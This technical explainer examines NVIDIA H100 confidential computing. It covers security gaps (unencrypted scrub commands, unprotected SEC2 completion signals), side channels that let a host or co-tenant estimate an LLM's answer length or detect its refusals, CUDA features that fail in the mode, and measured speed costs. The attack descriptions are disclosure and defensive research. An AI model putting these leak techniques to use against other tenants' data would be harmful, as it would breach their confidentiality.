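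When the driver frees a large block, it divides the block into chunks and signs a command to fill each one with zeros. SEC2 checks the signature, overwrites the chunk and updates a semaphore to signal that the driver can reuse the authentication tag's space. After the last chunk, SEC2 flushes the GPU's caches and signals that it has erased the whole block.

Gu and colleagues found that the driver signs these commands but does not encrypt them, so the host can read the commands that wipe memory and see when the wiping happens. They also found that SEC2's completion signals have no protection, so the host could change them.

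The signature stops the host from redirecting a wipe or shrinking it. A false completion signal is more worrying, because the driver might allocate memory that SEC2 has not yet cleared. The old data would still be in the CPR, where the firewall keeps the host out. The likely risk is that one program in the CVM could read data left by another. Because the GPU belongs to a single CVM, this matters mainly to a customer who runs programs for parties that do not trust each other. Gu and colleagues do not report testing such a case.

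NVIDIA could close the first gap in software. Early drivers signed these commands with the same key as the UVM driver's SEC2 commands. Later versions added two keys used only for scrubbing, one for signing the commands and one for encryption. The driver derives the encryption key but does not use it. Gu and colleagues guess that NVIDIA may be planning to encrypt the commands with it.

The second gap is harder to close because SEC2 cannot encrypt. A comment in NVIDIA's header file mentions SEC2 writing an authentication tag after the GPU encrypts data, but this conflicts with the list of keys, which includes none for protecting traffic from SEC2 to the CVM. The comment may be outdated, or it may refer to SEC2 by mistake instead of the copy engine. In principle, a copy engine could encrypt SEC2's signals, as it already does for the other channels.

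### CUDA's own commands

The traffic that would reveal most about a customer's program is also the hardest to examine. The CUDA user-mode driver submits kernels without going through the kernel-mode driver, and its code is closed. Gu and colleagues ran a test program that allocated memory, copied data and launched kernels, and could observe only the keys CUDA requested and its calls to the OpenSSL library. The rest of their account is what they call "reasoned speculation":

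| What CUDA sends | Ordinary route | Probable route in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| User data and kernel code | A copy engine reads it from main memory | The driver encrypts it, and a copy engine decrypts it into the CPR |
| Kernel arguments and launch settings | The driver writes them to memory that the CPU and GPU can both access | The driver encrypts them, and SEC2 or another engine fetches, checks and decrypts them |
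| Pushbuffers, rings and semaphores | Memory that the CPU and GPU can both access | The CPR, or encrypted in shared memory, perhaps with launch channels like the UVM driver's |

The first row has the best support, since other researchers have replaced CUDA's encryption of user data with their own code and still run models. The main evidence for the second row is that CUDA requests SEC2 keys for encrypting data and for signing commands.

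A kernel's launch settings include the number of threads and the memory it needs, which often depend on the size of the input. A host that could read them might estimate how long a prompt was or how many requests a server was handling together. Gu and colleagues could not determine whether CUDA also relies on SEC2 for completion signals, and they mark both the confidentiality and the integrity of this path as unknown. If CUDA does rely on SEC2, those signals would be in plaintext, as they are for scrubbing.

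SEC2's command buffers are signed but not encrypted, so *Confidential LLM Inference* goes too far when it states that the H100 encrypts and authenticates all command buffers, as well as kernels and data transfers, over PCIe. The paper also lists extra delay in launching kernels among the main sources of overhead, which is consistent with launches taking a protected route.

### Side channels

NVIDIA's engineers have written that encrypting and authenticating command buffers, synchronization primitives, exception metadata and other internal driver data prevents side-channel attacks on the user's data.

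The findings contradict part of this statement. NVIDIA does not encrypt all of the command buffers or synchronization primitives, and the host can still count faults and driver calls. Gu and colleagues did not recover prompts, weights or any other customer data from what they saw, so they have not shown that the protection fails. They conclude that the remaining leaks can let someone infer how a computation behaves and, in some cases, manipulate operations. Encryption makes such attacks harder, but it does not by itself hide the timing or length of messages crossing the bus.

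Gu and colleagues attribute the gaps to the age of NVIDIA's software. Much of it was written for machines on which the driver and GPU could trust the memory between them, and each path needs a separate update. They reported their findings to NVIDIA's security response team before publication. Their paper includes no reply from NVIDIA.

Other studies from 2026 show how much a program's traffic can reveal, although none of them attacks an H100 in confidential mode. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, placed an attacker and a victim on separate GPUs in the same server. The attacker only timed its own reads from main memory, which slowed down when the victim's GPU was writing there. It could estimate the length of a language model's answer from the length of each slowdown. The estimates ranked answers almost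 perfectly by length, with a correlation of 0.99. Where a model's refusals were shorter than its normal answers, the attacker could also detect refusals with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%.

The method worked from start to finish on only about two thirds of new victim processes. It required the victim to send data to main memory steadily, and a production setup with traffic in short bursts did not leak enough to exploit. Song and colleagues used ordinary workstation and server GPUs without confidential computing.

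Encryption would not remove this kind of signal, because the attacker never reads the victim's data. The H100's bounce buffers might weaken it by accident, because the slowdown depended on how many different pages the victim touched. At the same 4 gigabytes per second, a victim that kept reusing a small area had almost no effect on the attacker's reads. The driver also reuses a limited area for its bounce buffers, so another tenant might see little slowdown, though this has not been tested.

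*PAGE404* (2026) examines a different leak, in the hardware that controls when memory pages move between a CPU and a GPU. It shows that a process in one partition of a GPU can spy on workloads in another. The H100's confidential mode does not allow customers to share a GPU, which rules out this arrangement.

A hostile host can watch the shared memory directly, so it needs neither of these methods. *The Serialized Bridge* examines server software in which a language model returns its output to the CPU at every step of generation. A host might therefore be able to estimate the length of an answer without a key by counting these small encrypted transfers. Serving many users in one batch would make the count less informative. A host that carries the customer's network traffic may also be able to make a similar estimate from the packets.

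No published work shows how accurate such estimates would be on a confidential GPU. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, notes that language models access memory in a predictable sequence as they generate text, and that another tenant may be able to observe this even when the model runs in a TEE. It lists as an open problem, not yet studied systematically, the leaks specific to these models, including those from stored context and from techniques that predict several words ahead.

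## Which CUDA features change or stop working

Most CUDA programs run in confidential mode without changes because they never directly handle the encrypted transfer of data, commands and faults. In *The Developer's View to Secure an Application and Data on NVIDIA H100*, Nertney (2023) promised developers that their applications would run unmodified, but also listed functions that fail or behave differently.

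A programmer can predict most of these exceptions from what the program requires of the hardware:

- If the GPU has to use main memory directly, without a copy, the CPU blocks it from the CVM's private pages.
- If another device has to use the GPU's memory, the firewalls keep it out, and it has no session key.
- If a copy has to rearrange the data on the way, the encrypted route does not support it.
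- If several GPUs or processes work together, the result depends on the mode and on how many secure channels the GPU has.

The remaining gaps are in NVIDIA's software. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA separates features that are "incompatible with CC" from those it might enable in a future release. NVIDIA's operations guide, published later that year, describes how each function behaves in single-GPU mode and in PPCIe, but mostly drops this distinction. The guide is therefore the better source for what a function does now, while the August notes are better for checking whether NVIDIA might enable a missing feature later.

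Most of the blocked functions return `CUDA_ERROR_NOT_SUPPORTED`, so a program that checks for errors can switch to another method. Changes that produce no error are harder to find, such as event timers returning inaccurate times and pinned memory becoming a different kind of memory.

### One page of managed memory

`cudaMallocManaged` still works on a confidential H100. It returns a pointer that both the CPU and the GPU can use, and unified virtual memory (UVM) moves the pages behind it to whichever processor needs them. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that this works in confidential computing mode because NVIDIA extended UVM to encrypt and authenticate the pages and move them through bounce buffers.

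Suppose a program fills a managed array on the CPU and then starts a kernel that reads it. The route of one 4-kilobyte page follows from ordinary UVM behavior and the fault and command paths that Gu and colleagues traced:

1. A processing core uses an address on the page. The page is not in GPU memory, so the GPU logs a replayable fault.
2. The GSP encrypts the fault report and puts it in shared memory. The UVM driver decrypts the report and reads the address.
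3. The driver reserves space in the CPR and removes the page from the CPU's page tables, so that the program cannot change it during the move.
4. The driver encrypts the page with a kernel-mode key for one of the copy engines, and puts the ciphertext and tag in a bounce buffer.
5. The driver sends the copy command through its encrypted launch channels. The copy engine fetches the page, decrypts it into the CPR and checks the tag.
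6. Further commands update the GPU's page tables and make the GPU retry the access. The kernel then continues.

If the CPU later uses the same page, the CVM's operating system passes the resulting fault to the UVM driver. A copy engine encrypts the page into a bounce buffer, and the driver decrypts it into private memory. The program uses the same pointer throughout.

The page is only 256 AES blocks, but moving it also requires an encrypted fault report, encrypted commands and encrypted completion signals. This extra work is the same whether the kernel uses the whole page or one byte of it. Managed memory therefore works better for programs that go through their data in order than for those that access a large array in scattered order.

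### Pinned memory

An operating system can normally move a program's pages or write them to disk. Pinned memory stays at one physical address, so a GPU can read it by DMA at any time, and a CUDA kernel can use it over PCIe without copying it first. The GPU can't access the private memory of a confidential virtual machine (CVM) in either way, and the host could read any plaintext the program put in shared memory.

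According to Nertney, `cudaMallocHost` and `cudaHostAlloc`, which normally allocate pinned memory, fall back to `cudaMallocManaged` in confidential computing mode. Main memory is the preferred location for these pages, and a program can allocate more of them than would fit on the GPU. But access is slower because a page migrates to the GPU when a kernel uses it, whereas with the mode off the kernel would read the page in place.

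In confidential computing mode, `cudaMallocHost` and `cudaHostAlloc` still succeed, but they allocate managed memory instead of pinned memory. NVIDIA's first general release notes, from February 2024, seem to contradict this because they list CUDA functions that use pinned host memory as unsupported, though they add that UVM lets applications work "transparently". The notes are correct if "unsupported" refers to the direct access that pinning normally provides. NVIDIA's August 2025 list fits this reading, since it bars the functions that pin existing memory but not the two allocation functions.

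The substitution can still cause problems for software that inspects its pointers. A library may call `cuPointerGetAttribute` to check what kind of memory it has received and choose the fastest way to copy it. NVIDIA warns in its operations guide that this function reports memory from `cudaMallocHost` as device memory and marks it as managed. A library that expects pinned host memory may therefore choose the wrong copy method. The guide describes this behavior only for PPCIe, but single-GPU mode probably works the same way because it uses the same substitution.

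The type of allocation also determines which driver encrypts the data in a `cudaMemcpyAsync` call. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Memory Allocation and Data Copy in CC Mode*, the CUDA user-mode driver encrypts data from an ordinary CPU buffer and stages it in a bounce buffer. The UVM driver does this instead for memory allocated with `cudaMallocHost`, `cudaHostAlloc` or `cudaMallocManaged`.

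This undermines the standard CUDA advice to pin any buffer that the program copies often. Pinning helps on an ordinary machine because the copy engine can read the buffer directly. In a CVM, the CPU has to encrypt the data first, however the program allocated the buffer. The forum reply adds that carefully written explicit copies can outperform UVM when data moves in complicated ways, but that UVM is close to ideal in many cases. A developer porting a program should probably test both.

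Programs that use pinned memory for signaling need more attention. For example, a kernel might run continuously and check a pinned variable that the CPU sets when new work arrives. With managed memory, the page holding that variable could migrate whenever access switches between the CPU and GPU. The results might still be correct, but each check could require an encrypted page move.

### Host registration and stream memory operations

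The function `cudaHostRegister` pins memory the program has already allocated, for example with `malloc`, and makes it available to the GPU. In confidential mode, `cudaHostRegister` and its driver-level equivalent, `cuMemHostRegister`, return an error. NVIDIA classes both as incompatible with confidential computing.

NVIDIA's driver can substitute managed memory in `cudaMallocHost` because it chooses the pages before the program stores anything in them. With `cudaHostRegister`, the pages already exist in private memory, and the program may have other pointers to them. The driver could convert them to shared memory, but this would expose everything on those pages to the host, including unrelated data.

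Nertney describes registration as rarely used and easy to replace with CUDA's own allocation functions. Replacing it is easy for a program that controls its own memory, but harder for one that receives large buffers from another library, which would need an extra copy. Such a program can instead leave the buffer where it is and call `cudaMemcpy`, since the user-mode driver accepts ordinary memory as a source.

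The same restriction can affect libraries. Nertney's 2023 talk lists NVIDIA Performance Primitives (NPP), a library for image and signal processing, as working in confidential mode. It is safer to rely on the later release notes, from February 2024 and August 2025, which both warn that NPP might not work, because some of its optimized routines use pinned memory.

For a related reason, stream memory operations return an error on host memory allocated with `cudaMallocHost`, `cudaHostAlloc` or `cuMemAllocHost`. A stream is a queue of GPU work. Some of these operations, such as `cuStreamWaitValue32`, make the queue wait until a memory location holds a certain value, and others write a value when the queue reaches them. NVIDIA classes their use on this host memory as incompatible too. The same operations work on GPU memory, according to Nertney, so a program can usually move the value there.

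NVIDIA does not explain why these operations cannot use the managed memory that now backs such pointers. A likely reason is that migration depends on replayable faults, which the processing cores generate. The part of the GPU that reads the queue may be unable to wait for a page to arrive and then retry.

In these cases, the incompatibility is with the bounce-buffer design. In its February 2024 notes, NVIDIA attributes the restriction to "the current generation of CC systems", whose CPUs prevent devices from accessing private memory. Trusted I/O removes that barrier, so a later GPU could in principle support host registration, though the H100 could not.

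### Copies into CUDA arrays

CUDA arrays hold images and other grids that kernels read through the GPU's texture hardware. Main memory normally stores an image row by row, which NVIDIA calls a pitch-linear layout. A CUDA array may use a block-linear layout, which stores the data in small rectangular tiles so that neighboring pixels are close in memory. On an ordinary GPU, a copy from main memory into an array can also convert the layout.

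In confidential mode, copies between main memory and a CUDA array return an error. NVIDIA classifies these copies as incompatible because the secure copy might have to convert data between their memory layouts. The copy engine apparently cannot decrypt data and rearrange it in the same operation.

Whether `cudaMemcpy3D` works depends on its arguments. The operations guide lists it as supported for ordinary memory but unsupported for block-linear arrays, so searching a program for function names is not enough to identify every unsupported call.

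The workaround is to copy the data into an ordinary GPU buffer first, then from that buffer into the array. The second copy stays inside the CPR and needs no encryption. Neither the August notes nor the guide lists `cuMemcpyDtoA`, the driver function for the second copy, as blocked, so this should work.

This restriction affects image processing and some simulations much more than language models, which mainly use ordinary buffers. In August 2025, NVIDIA expected 11 sample programs to fail in confidential mode, and six of them have "texture" in their names.

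### Peer access between GPUs

Peer access lets one GPU read and write another's memory. Each CVM has only one GPU, so all the functions that set up peer access return an error. Even `cudaDeviceCanAccessPeer`, which normally gives a yes or no answer, returns an error. A program that ignores the error code and reads only the answer might use a meaningless value. NVIDIA called the one-GPU limit temporary, so the design does not rule out adding peer access later.

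PPCIe, which gives one CVM eight GPUs, supports peer access, but only over NVLink. A program must first enable access between two GPUs with `cudaDeviceEnablePeerAccess`, and can then copy between them with `cudaMemcpyAsync`. The dedicated peer-copy functions, `cudaMemcpyPeer` and its variants, return an error even in PPCIe.

On an ordinary machine, CUDA can copy between two GPUs through main memory if they have no direct connection. According to the operations guide, PPCIe does not support this fallback, and any function that relies on it fails. A program that runs slowly on an ordinary server because it doesn't enable peer access would therefore stop working in PPCIe.

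Most AI software leaves these details to a communication library. In PPCIe, that library must be NCCL, so programs with their own communication code may need changes. According to NVIDIA, the multicast functions, which let several GPUs share one memory object, return an error, and kernels that synchronize across GPUs through `multi_grid_group` fail with an illegal address error.

CUDA interprocess communication (IPC) lets one process pass another a handle to its GPU memory. It works in single-GPU mode but returns an error in PPCIe, and NVIDIA gives no reason for the difference. Support in single-GPU mode appears to be recent. In February 2024, NVIDIA listed its IPC sample program among those that would not run in confidential mode, but according to the August 2025 notes, the program is expected to fail only in PPCIe.

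Processes in PPCIe can still share memory through a newer function, `cuMemImportFromShareableHandle`. However, if the memory belongs to a GPU that is not visible to the importing process, copies between that memory and the CPU may fail asynchronously, so the error appears at a later call and is difficult to trace. This can easily happen because many programs run one process per GPU and hide the other seven GPUs from it. Making all eight GPUs visible to every process should avoid the problem.

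### GPUDirect RDMA and other outside resources

GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read and write GPU memory without copying the data through main memory. Large training jobs use it to exchange results between servers. NVIDIA classifies it as incompatible with confidential computing. Nertney explains that only the CPU and the GPU have established trust, so other devices cannot directly access the memory of either.

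A confidential job can still span several servers, but it loses the direct path between them. The GPU encrypts the data into a bounce buffer, and the CPU decrypts it into private memory. The CPU then encrypts it again for the network and places it in another shared buffer for the network card. Each byte is therefore encrypted twice and decrypted once before it leaves the server.

NVIDIA also blocks the functions that import external memory and semaphores. These functions let CUDA use memory or synchronization objects created by another programming interface, such as the graphics interface Vulkan. The August notes list them as incompatible because a trusted execution environment may not interact with external resources.

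A simpler reason is that the H100's confidential mode does not support graphics. The explanation above is too broad, because a Vulkan program in the same CVM would be inside the trusted environment. The lack of graphics support also rules out the functions that share data between CUDA and OpenGL, Direct3D, EGL or VDPAU. NVIDIA also lists OptiX, its ray-tracing software, as unsupported.

NVIDIA's notes list both host registration and graphics as incompatible with confidential mode. Host registration fails because the CPU prevents the GPU from using registered memory. For graphics, NVIDIA says only that it aimed Hopper's confidential mode at computation, which sounds more like a product decision than a technical barrier. On an H100 in this mode, a program that displays its results has to copy them to the CVM and draw them on the CPU or on another machine.

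### Event timing and other missing support

CUDA events mark points in a stream, and `cudaEventElapsedTime` returns the time between two of them. Developers often use it to measure how long a kernel takes. In August 2025, NVIDIA listed the function as unsupported but a candidate for support in a future release. The later operations guide describes it as "Inaccurate. Not recommended".

An inaccurate timing from CUDA events may do more harm than an error, because the number looks plausible and nothing signals that it is wrong. A benchmark that uses events could overstate or understate the overhead of confidential computing. A program can instead read the CPU's clock before submitting the work and again after waiting for the GPU to finish. This measurement includes the submission delay, so it is more reliable for long runs than for a single short kernel.

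The Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets kernels from several processes run on one GPU at the same time, was unsupported in August 2025. NVIDIA said it might enable MPS later, but the operations guide still lists it as unsupported. Without MPS, processes generally have to take turns on the GPU. A developer can often combine them into one process that submits work through several streams.

NVIDIA puts two kinds of version compatibility in the same category. Outside confidential mode, a program built with a newer CUDA toolkit can often run on an older driver. In confidential mode, operators should use a driver and toolkit that NVIDIA released together, such as driver 580.65.06 with CUDA 13.0. Prebuilt containers can cause problems because their toolkit may be newer than the driver in the CVM. The last item on the list is `cuMemBatchDecompressAsync`, which decompresses batches of data and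 currently returns an error.

Programmatic dependent launch saves time by letting a second kernel start before the first has finished. According to NVIDIA's August notes, it is incompatible with confidential mode, but programs that use it should still work, without the expected overlap. The operations guide makes an exception for programs that launch the kernels through CUDA Graphs, which submit a whole set of operations at once. For these programs, the feature works as it does outside confidential mode.

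### The limit on contexts

Each process that uses the GPU normally has its own CUDA context, which holds the program's state on the GPU, including its memory allocations and loaded kernels. In February 2024, NVIDIA limited an H100 in confidential computing mode to 18 contexts at a time, because the whole system shares a limited number of secure copy-engine channels. A server that ran a separate process for each user could therefore serve at most 18 users at once.

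NVIDIA no longer publishes that figure. The August 2025 notes omit it, and in the operations guide NVIDIA states only that the maximum depends on the system's configuration and the GPU. The guide gives the same cause for the limit, so a limit still exists, but it may no longer be 18.

The number of copy engines or keys alone can't explain the limit, because several channels can share both. The limit also seems to vary between GPUs. In the August 2025 notes, NVIDIA describes a Blackwell bug that limits video decoding to 28 sessions when each has its own context, which implies that a Blackwell GPU can hold at least 28 contexts.

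An operator who needs many processes should test the limit on the actual machine and driver by opening contexts until one fails. Serving several users from one process avoids the limit, but those users lose the operating system's separation between processes.

### Features, causes and substitutes

| Feature | Behavior on a confidential H100 | Reason | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed memory | Works, with encrypted page migration | The UVM driver moves pages through bounce buffers | None needed |
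| Pinned allocation (`cudaMallocHost`) | Works, but returns managed memory | The GPU cannot access private pages | Ordinary memory with explicit copies, if faster |
| Host registration | Error | Ruled out: the memory is already private | CUDA allocation functions or `cudaMemcpy` |
| Stream memory operations on pinned pointers | Error | Ruled out: the GPU cannot access the location directly | A value in GPU memory |
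| Copies between main memory and CUDA arrays | Error | Ruled out: the secure copy might have to change the layout | A copy through an ordinary GPU buffer |
| Peer access, single-GPU mode | Error | Missing so far: one GPU per CVM | PPCIe |
| Peer access, PPCIe | Works over NVLink only | No support for peer traffic over PCIe | NCCL for communication code |
| CUDA IPC | Works in single-GPU mode, error in PPCIe | NVIDIA gives none | NCCL or shareable memory handles |
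| GPUDirect RDMA | Unavailable | Ruled out: other devices are not trusted | Transfers through the CVM's private memory |
| External memory and semaphores | Error | Ruled out: no interaction with outside resources | CUDA's own memory and events |
| Graphics interoperation | Error | Ruled out: the mode supports computation only | Drawing on the CPU or another machine |
| Event timing | Returns inaccurate times | Missing so far | The CPU's clock, after waiting for the GPU |
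| Multi-Process Service | Unavailable | Missing so far | One process with several streams |
| Newer toolkit on an older driver | Unavailable | Missing so far | The driver and toolkit from the same release |
| Programmatic dependent launch | Works without overlap | NVIDIA gives none | CUDA Graphs |
| Many concurrent contexts | Limited, with no published number | Limited number of secure copy channels | Fewer processes |

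## What the encryption costs in speed

Confidential mode can slow a program down even if its code needs no changes. The H100 computes at its usual speed once it has its data and commands, but moving them between the CVM and the GPU takes longer. Speed losses measured on H100s range from almost nothing, for a large language model that stays on the GPU, to 88%, for one that the GPU must keep fetching from main memory.

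### What keeps its speed

The encryption does not slow arithmetic or reduce GPU memory bandwidth, because the processing cores work on plaintext in unencrypted memory. In *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025) ran standard CUDA benchmarks on a 94 GB H100 NVL attached to a TDX virtual machine. Kernels that did not use managed memory took 0.48% longer on average.

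Kernels that used managed memory were much slower in confidential computing mode because they had to wait for encrypted pages. Compared with explicit copies on an ordinary machine, managed memory made kernels 5.29 times slower on average with the mode off and 189 times slower with it on. These figures overstate the effect on a whole program because they leave out the time that explicit copies take before the kernel starts.

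Allocating and freeing memory also take longer. Yang and colleagues found that `cudaMalloc` took 5.67 times as long in confidential mode and `cudaFree` 10.54 times as long. This has little effect on a program that allocates its memory once at startup.

Confidential mode does not seem to increase power use. Asad and Grunseid found that a B200 drew the same power or slightly less in this mode, because it spent more time idle. The driver reserved an extra 700 megabytes of GPU memory, less than half a percent of the total.

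### A formula for the added time

Confidential mode adds a cost for each byte that the CPU encrypts or decrypts, and a cost for each kernel launch or small copy, whatever its size. The added time is roughly

Δ*t* = *D* × (1/*R*ₒₙ − 1/*R*ₒff) + *N* × *c*

where *D* is the amount of data, *R*ₒₙ and *R*ₒff are the transfer speeds with the mode on and off, *N* is the number of calls, and *c* is the extra time per call.

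Suppose a customer loads 70 gigabytes of weights, such as a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each. At the 55.3 gigabytes per second that Tan and colleagues measured on an H100 with the mode off, the transfer takes 1.3 seconds. The table compares this with three other speeds:

| Speed | Source of the figure | Time for 70 GB | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55.3 GB/s | Ordinary PCIe copy to an H100 | 1.3 s | None |
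| 4 GB/s | NVIDIA's 2023 figure for the H100 | 17.5 s | 16.2 s |
| 10 GB/s | Bounce-buffer path measured on a B200 in 2026 | 7.0 s | 5.7 s |
| 13.9 GB/s | AES-GCM on one core of the B200's server | 5.0 s | 3.8 s |

The last row shows the fastest the copy could go if one CPU core did nothing but encrypt, and is not a measured transfer. The second term of the formula barely matters here. A 32-byte copy to the H100 takes about 13.5 microseconds longer in confidential mode, so 1,000 separate copy calls would add only 0.0135 seconds.

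The speed of a single CPU core seems to explain most of the variation in copy speed between machines. Yang and colleagues fixed their processor at 2.1 gigahertz and measured copies at 3.03 gigabytes per second, slightly below the 3.36 gigabytes per second that one core could encrypt. Tan and colleagues reached 5.83 gigabytes per second on a similar Intel processor at 4.1 gigahertz. Both the clock speed and the copy speed were about 1.9 times as high.

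An H100 may not reach 10 gigabytes per second, because the B200's server had a newer Intel processor than NVIDIA supports with Hopper. Asad and Grunseid also report only 3.5 gigabytes per second in another test on the B200 and don't explain the difference. At that speed, loading the weights would take 20 seconds.

#### When calls cost more than bytes

The balance between the two terms reverses when a language model generates text. At each step, the model produces one token (a word or part of a word) for each user. Only a few kilobytes cross the bus per step, but the CPU may have to launch hundreds of kernels.

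On the B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per launch with the mode off and 15.7 with it on, about 12 microseconds more. They then ran Qwen3.5-9B in vLLM, a program for serving language models, with eight requests at a time. Each step involved about 185 launches, so the formula predicts an added 2.3 milliseconds per step. The time per step rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, almost exactly as predicted, and throughput fell by a third.

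Confidential mode slows launches less on Hopper than on Blackwell. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found that a series of launches took about twice as long in confidential mode on an H200, a Hopper GPU with more memory than the H100, and 3.5 times as long on a Blackwell B300. They work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference. On the H100 NVL, Yang and colleagues measured an average increase of only 42%.

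The cause of the launch delay is less clear than its size. Asad and Grunseid attribute it to encrypted calls to the GSP. But the kernel-mode driver makes those calls, and Gu and colleagues found that CUDA submits kernels without going through that driver. Yang and colleagues traced a launch and attribute the delay to the exits they saw from the CVM to the hypervisor. Their trace included setting up a bounce buffer, and they found that a kernel's first launch takes much longer than later ones, so the trace may not represent a typical launch.

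#### When a small copy stops the whole program

The formula can greatly underestimate the loss if a delay prevents the CPU and GPU from working at the same time. After each step, the GPU sends the chosen token back to the CPU. Normally, this copy runs in the background while the CPU prepares the next step. In confidential mode, the copy call can block the program, so the GPU finishes its step and sits idle until the CPU has prepared the next one.

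Asad and Grunseid observed this on a B200 with Qwen3-8B and SGLang, another serving program. Throughput fell by 34–39%, and with 64 requests in progress, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. Decrypting one token takes almost no time, but the program can no longer do its other work while the GPU is computing.

### Serving language models on one H100

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, July 2026) is the most recent test of the H100 itself. It used a Google Cloud machine with one 80-gigabyte H100 and 26 virtual CPU cores. The machine served Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion for each token. In the first experiment, requests arrived at a fixed rate.

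| Model and load | Measure | Mode off | Mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 10 requests/s | Average time to first token | 280 s | 341 s | +21.8% |
| Mistral-7B, 10 requests/s | Total output | 1,459 tokens/s | 1,239 tokens/s | −15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests/s | Average time to first token | 395 s | 504 s | +27.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests/s | Total output | 994 tokens/s | 820 tokens/s | −17.5% |

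Wang and colleagues describe the drops in output as 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the difference by the output in confidential mode. These percentages therefore measure the extra capacity an operator would need to make up for the loss.

The waits lasted several minutes because requests arrived much faster than the GPU could handle them. An average Mistral answer was about 1,000 tokens long, since it took another 35 seconds after the first token at 28.5 tokens per second. Across all requests, the GPU generated 1,459 tokens per second, enough to finish about one and a half such answers each second, while ten new requests arrived. Most of the time to first token was therefore spent in a queue. A slower server builds up a longer queue, so the increases of 21.8% and 27.8% do not measure how much confidential mode would delay a user on a server with spare capacity.

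The second experiment avoided this problem by keeping a fixed number of requests in progress and starting a new one whenever another finished. With 100 in progress, Mistral's throughput fell from 1.54 to 1.32 requests per second, a loss of 14%. Qwen's maximum fell from 1.01 to 0.84, a loss of 17%.

With the mode on, Qwen also reached its maximum at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. At 32, the median time to first token was 20.8 seconds with the mode on and 2.9 seconds with it off, because the confidential server was already full. An operator who tested only at light load would miss this delay. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point, then testing the actual model. They did not profile the system, so their results do not show how much of the loss comes from launches, copies or the CVM itself.

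#### A smaller loss, and a comparison with CPUs

In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* reported much smaller losses of 4.4% to 7.5%. The researchers ran Llama2 7B in vLLM 0.8.5 on an Azure machine with an H100 NVL GPU and an AMD processor. The loss shrank with larger batches or longer inputs, since both give the GPU more computation per launch.

They also compared the H100 with running the model entirely on an Intel CPU under TDX. The GPU was faster, but it costs more to rent. At Google Cloud's prices for spare capacity, a million tokens from the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much as from the CPU in small batches. The costs evened out at a batch of 128 requests. Longer inputs also favored the GPU. At a batch of four, doubling the input length turned the CPU's 86% cost advantage into a 10% disadvantage.

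A CPU may therefore be cheaper for a small model with little traffic, and its memory is encrypted, unlike the H100's. But the comparison depends on rental prices and covers a 7-billion-parameter model, which leaves much of an H100 unused.

#### The 2024 benchmark

The often-cited figure of "less than 7%" for the H100 comes from Zhu, Yin and colleagues' *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). They tested vLLM 0.5.4, a version now long out of date. When the H100 handled one request at a time, Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.85% of its speed, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 lost 4.58%, and Llama-3.1-70B had no measurable loss.

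In tests by Zhu and colleagues, confidential mode added 0.56 milliseconds per token to the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.69 to Phi-3, almost the same amount. The percentage overhead was lower for Phi-3 because it took nearly twice as long to produce each token. This seems to explain the results more precisely than the researchers' conclusion that the overhead falls as models grow.

The result for the 70-billion-parameter model means less than it seems to. In this test, the model produced 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 400 milliseconds, so a delay of 0.6 milliseconds would have been too small to distinguish from measurement noise. A faster implementation would make the delay more visible. On the H200, where it ran faster, the model lost 2.3% of its speed.

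### Swapping models and offloading weights

Speed losses are much larger when weights cross the bus during normal operation. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested a server that held one model at a time and switched among three as requests arrived. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and took up 16, 17 and 27 gigabytes. Each test ran for 20 minutes on an 80-gigabyte H100.

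Throughput was 45% to 70% higher with confidential mode off, which means that turning it on cost 31% to 41%. Slow responses also caused more requests to miss their deadlines:

| Deadline | Requests completed in time, mode off | Requests completed in time, mode on |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 70% | 50% |
| 60 seconds | 85% | 70% |
| 80 seconds | Over 90% | Over 90% |

Once a model was on the GPU, it processed requests equally fast with confidential computing on or off. The difference in overall speed came from loading models onto the GPU. At 4 gigabytes per second, loading the largest model takes 6.7 seconds, compared with half a second at ordinary PCIe speed. The GPU spent less than half its time on inference even with confidential computing off, so this workload was unusually sensitive to loading times.

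The slowdown is even greater when a model is too large for the GPU's memory, because the GPU has to fetch part of the model at every step. Tan and colleagues ran OPT-66B, which needs 132 gigabytes, on an 80-gigabyte H100. They used FlexGen, a program that keeps some of a model's layers in main memory and loads them in turn. Confidential mode reduced throughput by up to 88.2%.

Even a model that fits in GPU memory can run into this problem. As a language model generates text, it stores intermediate results for each conversation in the KV cache. When the GPU runs out of room, vLLM moves some of this cache to main memory and brings it back later. With OPT-30B, whose weights fill 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, Tan and colleagues found little difference between the modes at low traffic. Under heavier traffic, vLLM began to swap, and performance fell by 33% to 53%.

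### Training

As with inference, confidential mode slows training on one GPU less when batches are larger. Yang and colleagues trained six image-recognition networks on an H100. Confidential mode reduced throughput by an average of 24% with 64 images per batch and 7.3% with 1,024.

Training on several GPUs adds traffic between them. In data-parallel training, each GPU holds a copy of the model and works on different examples. The GPUs then combine their gradients, the corrections to the weights, by passing pieces around a ring. With *n* GPUs, adding up the pieces takes *n* − 1 steps and distributing the totals takes another *n* − 1. If the links are encrypted, each GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another at every step, and each of these operations also involves an authentication tag.

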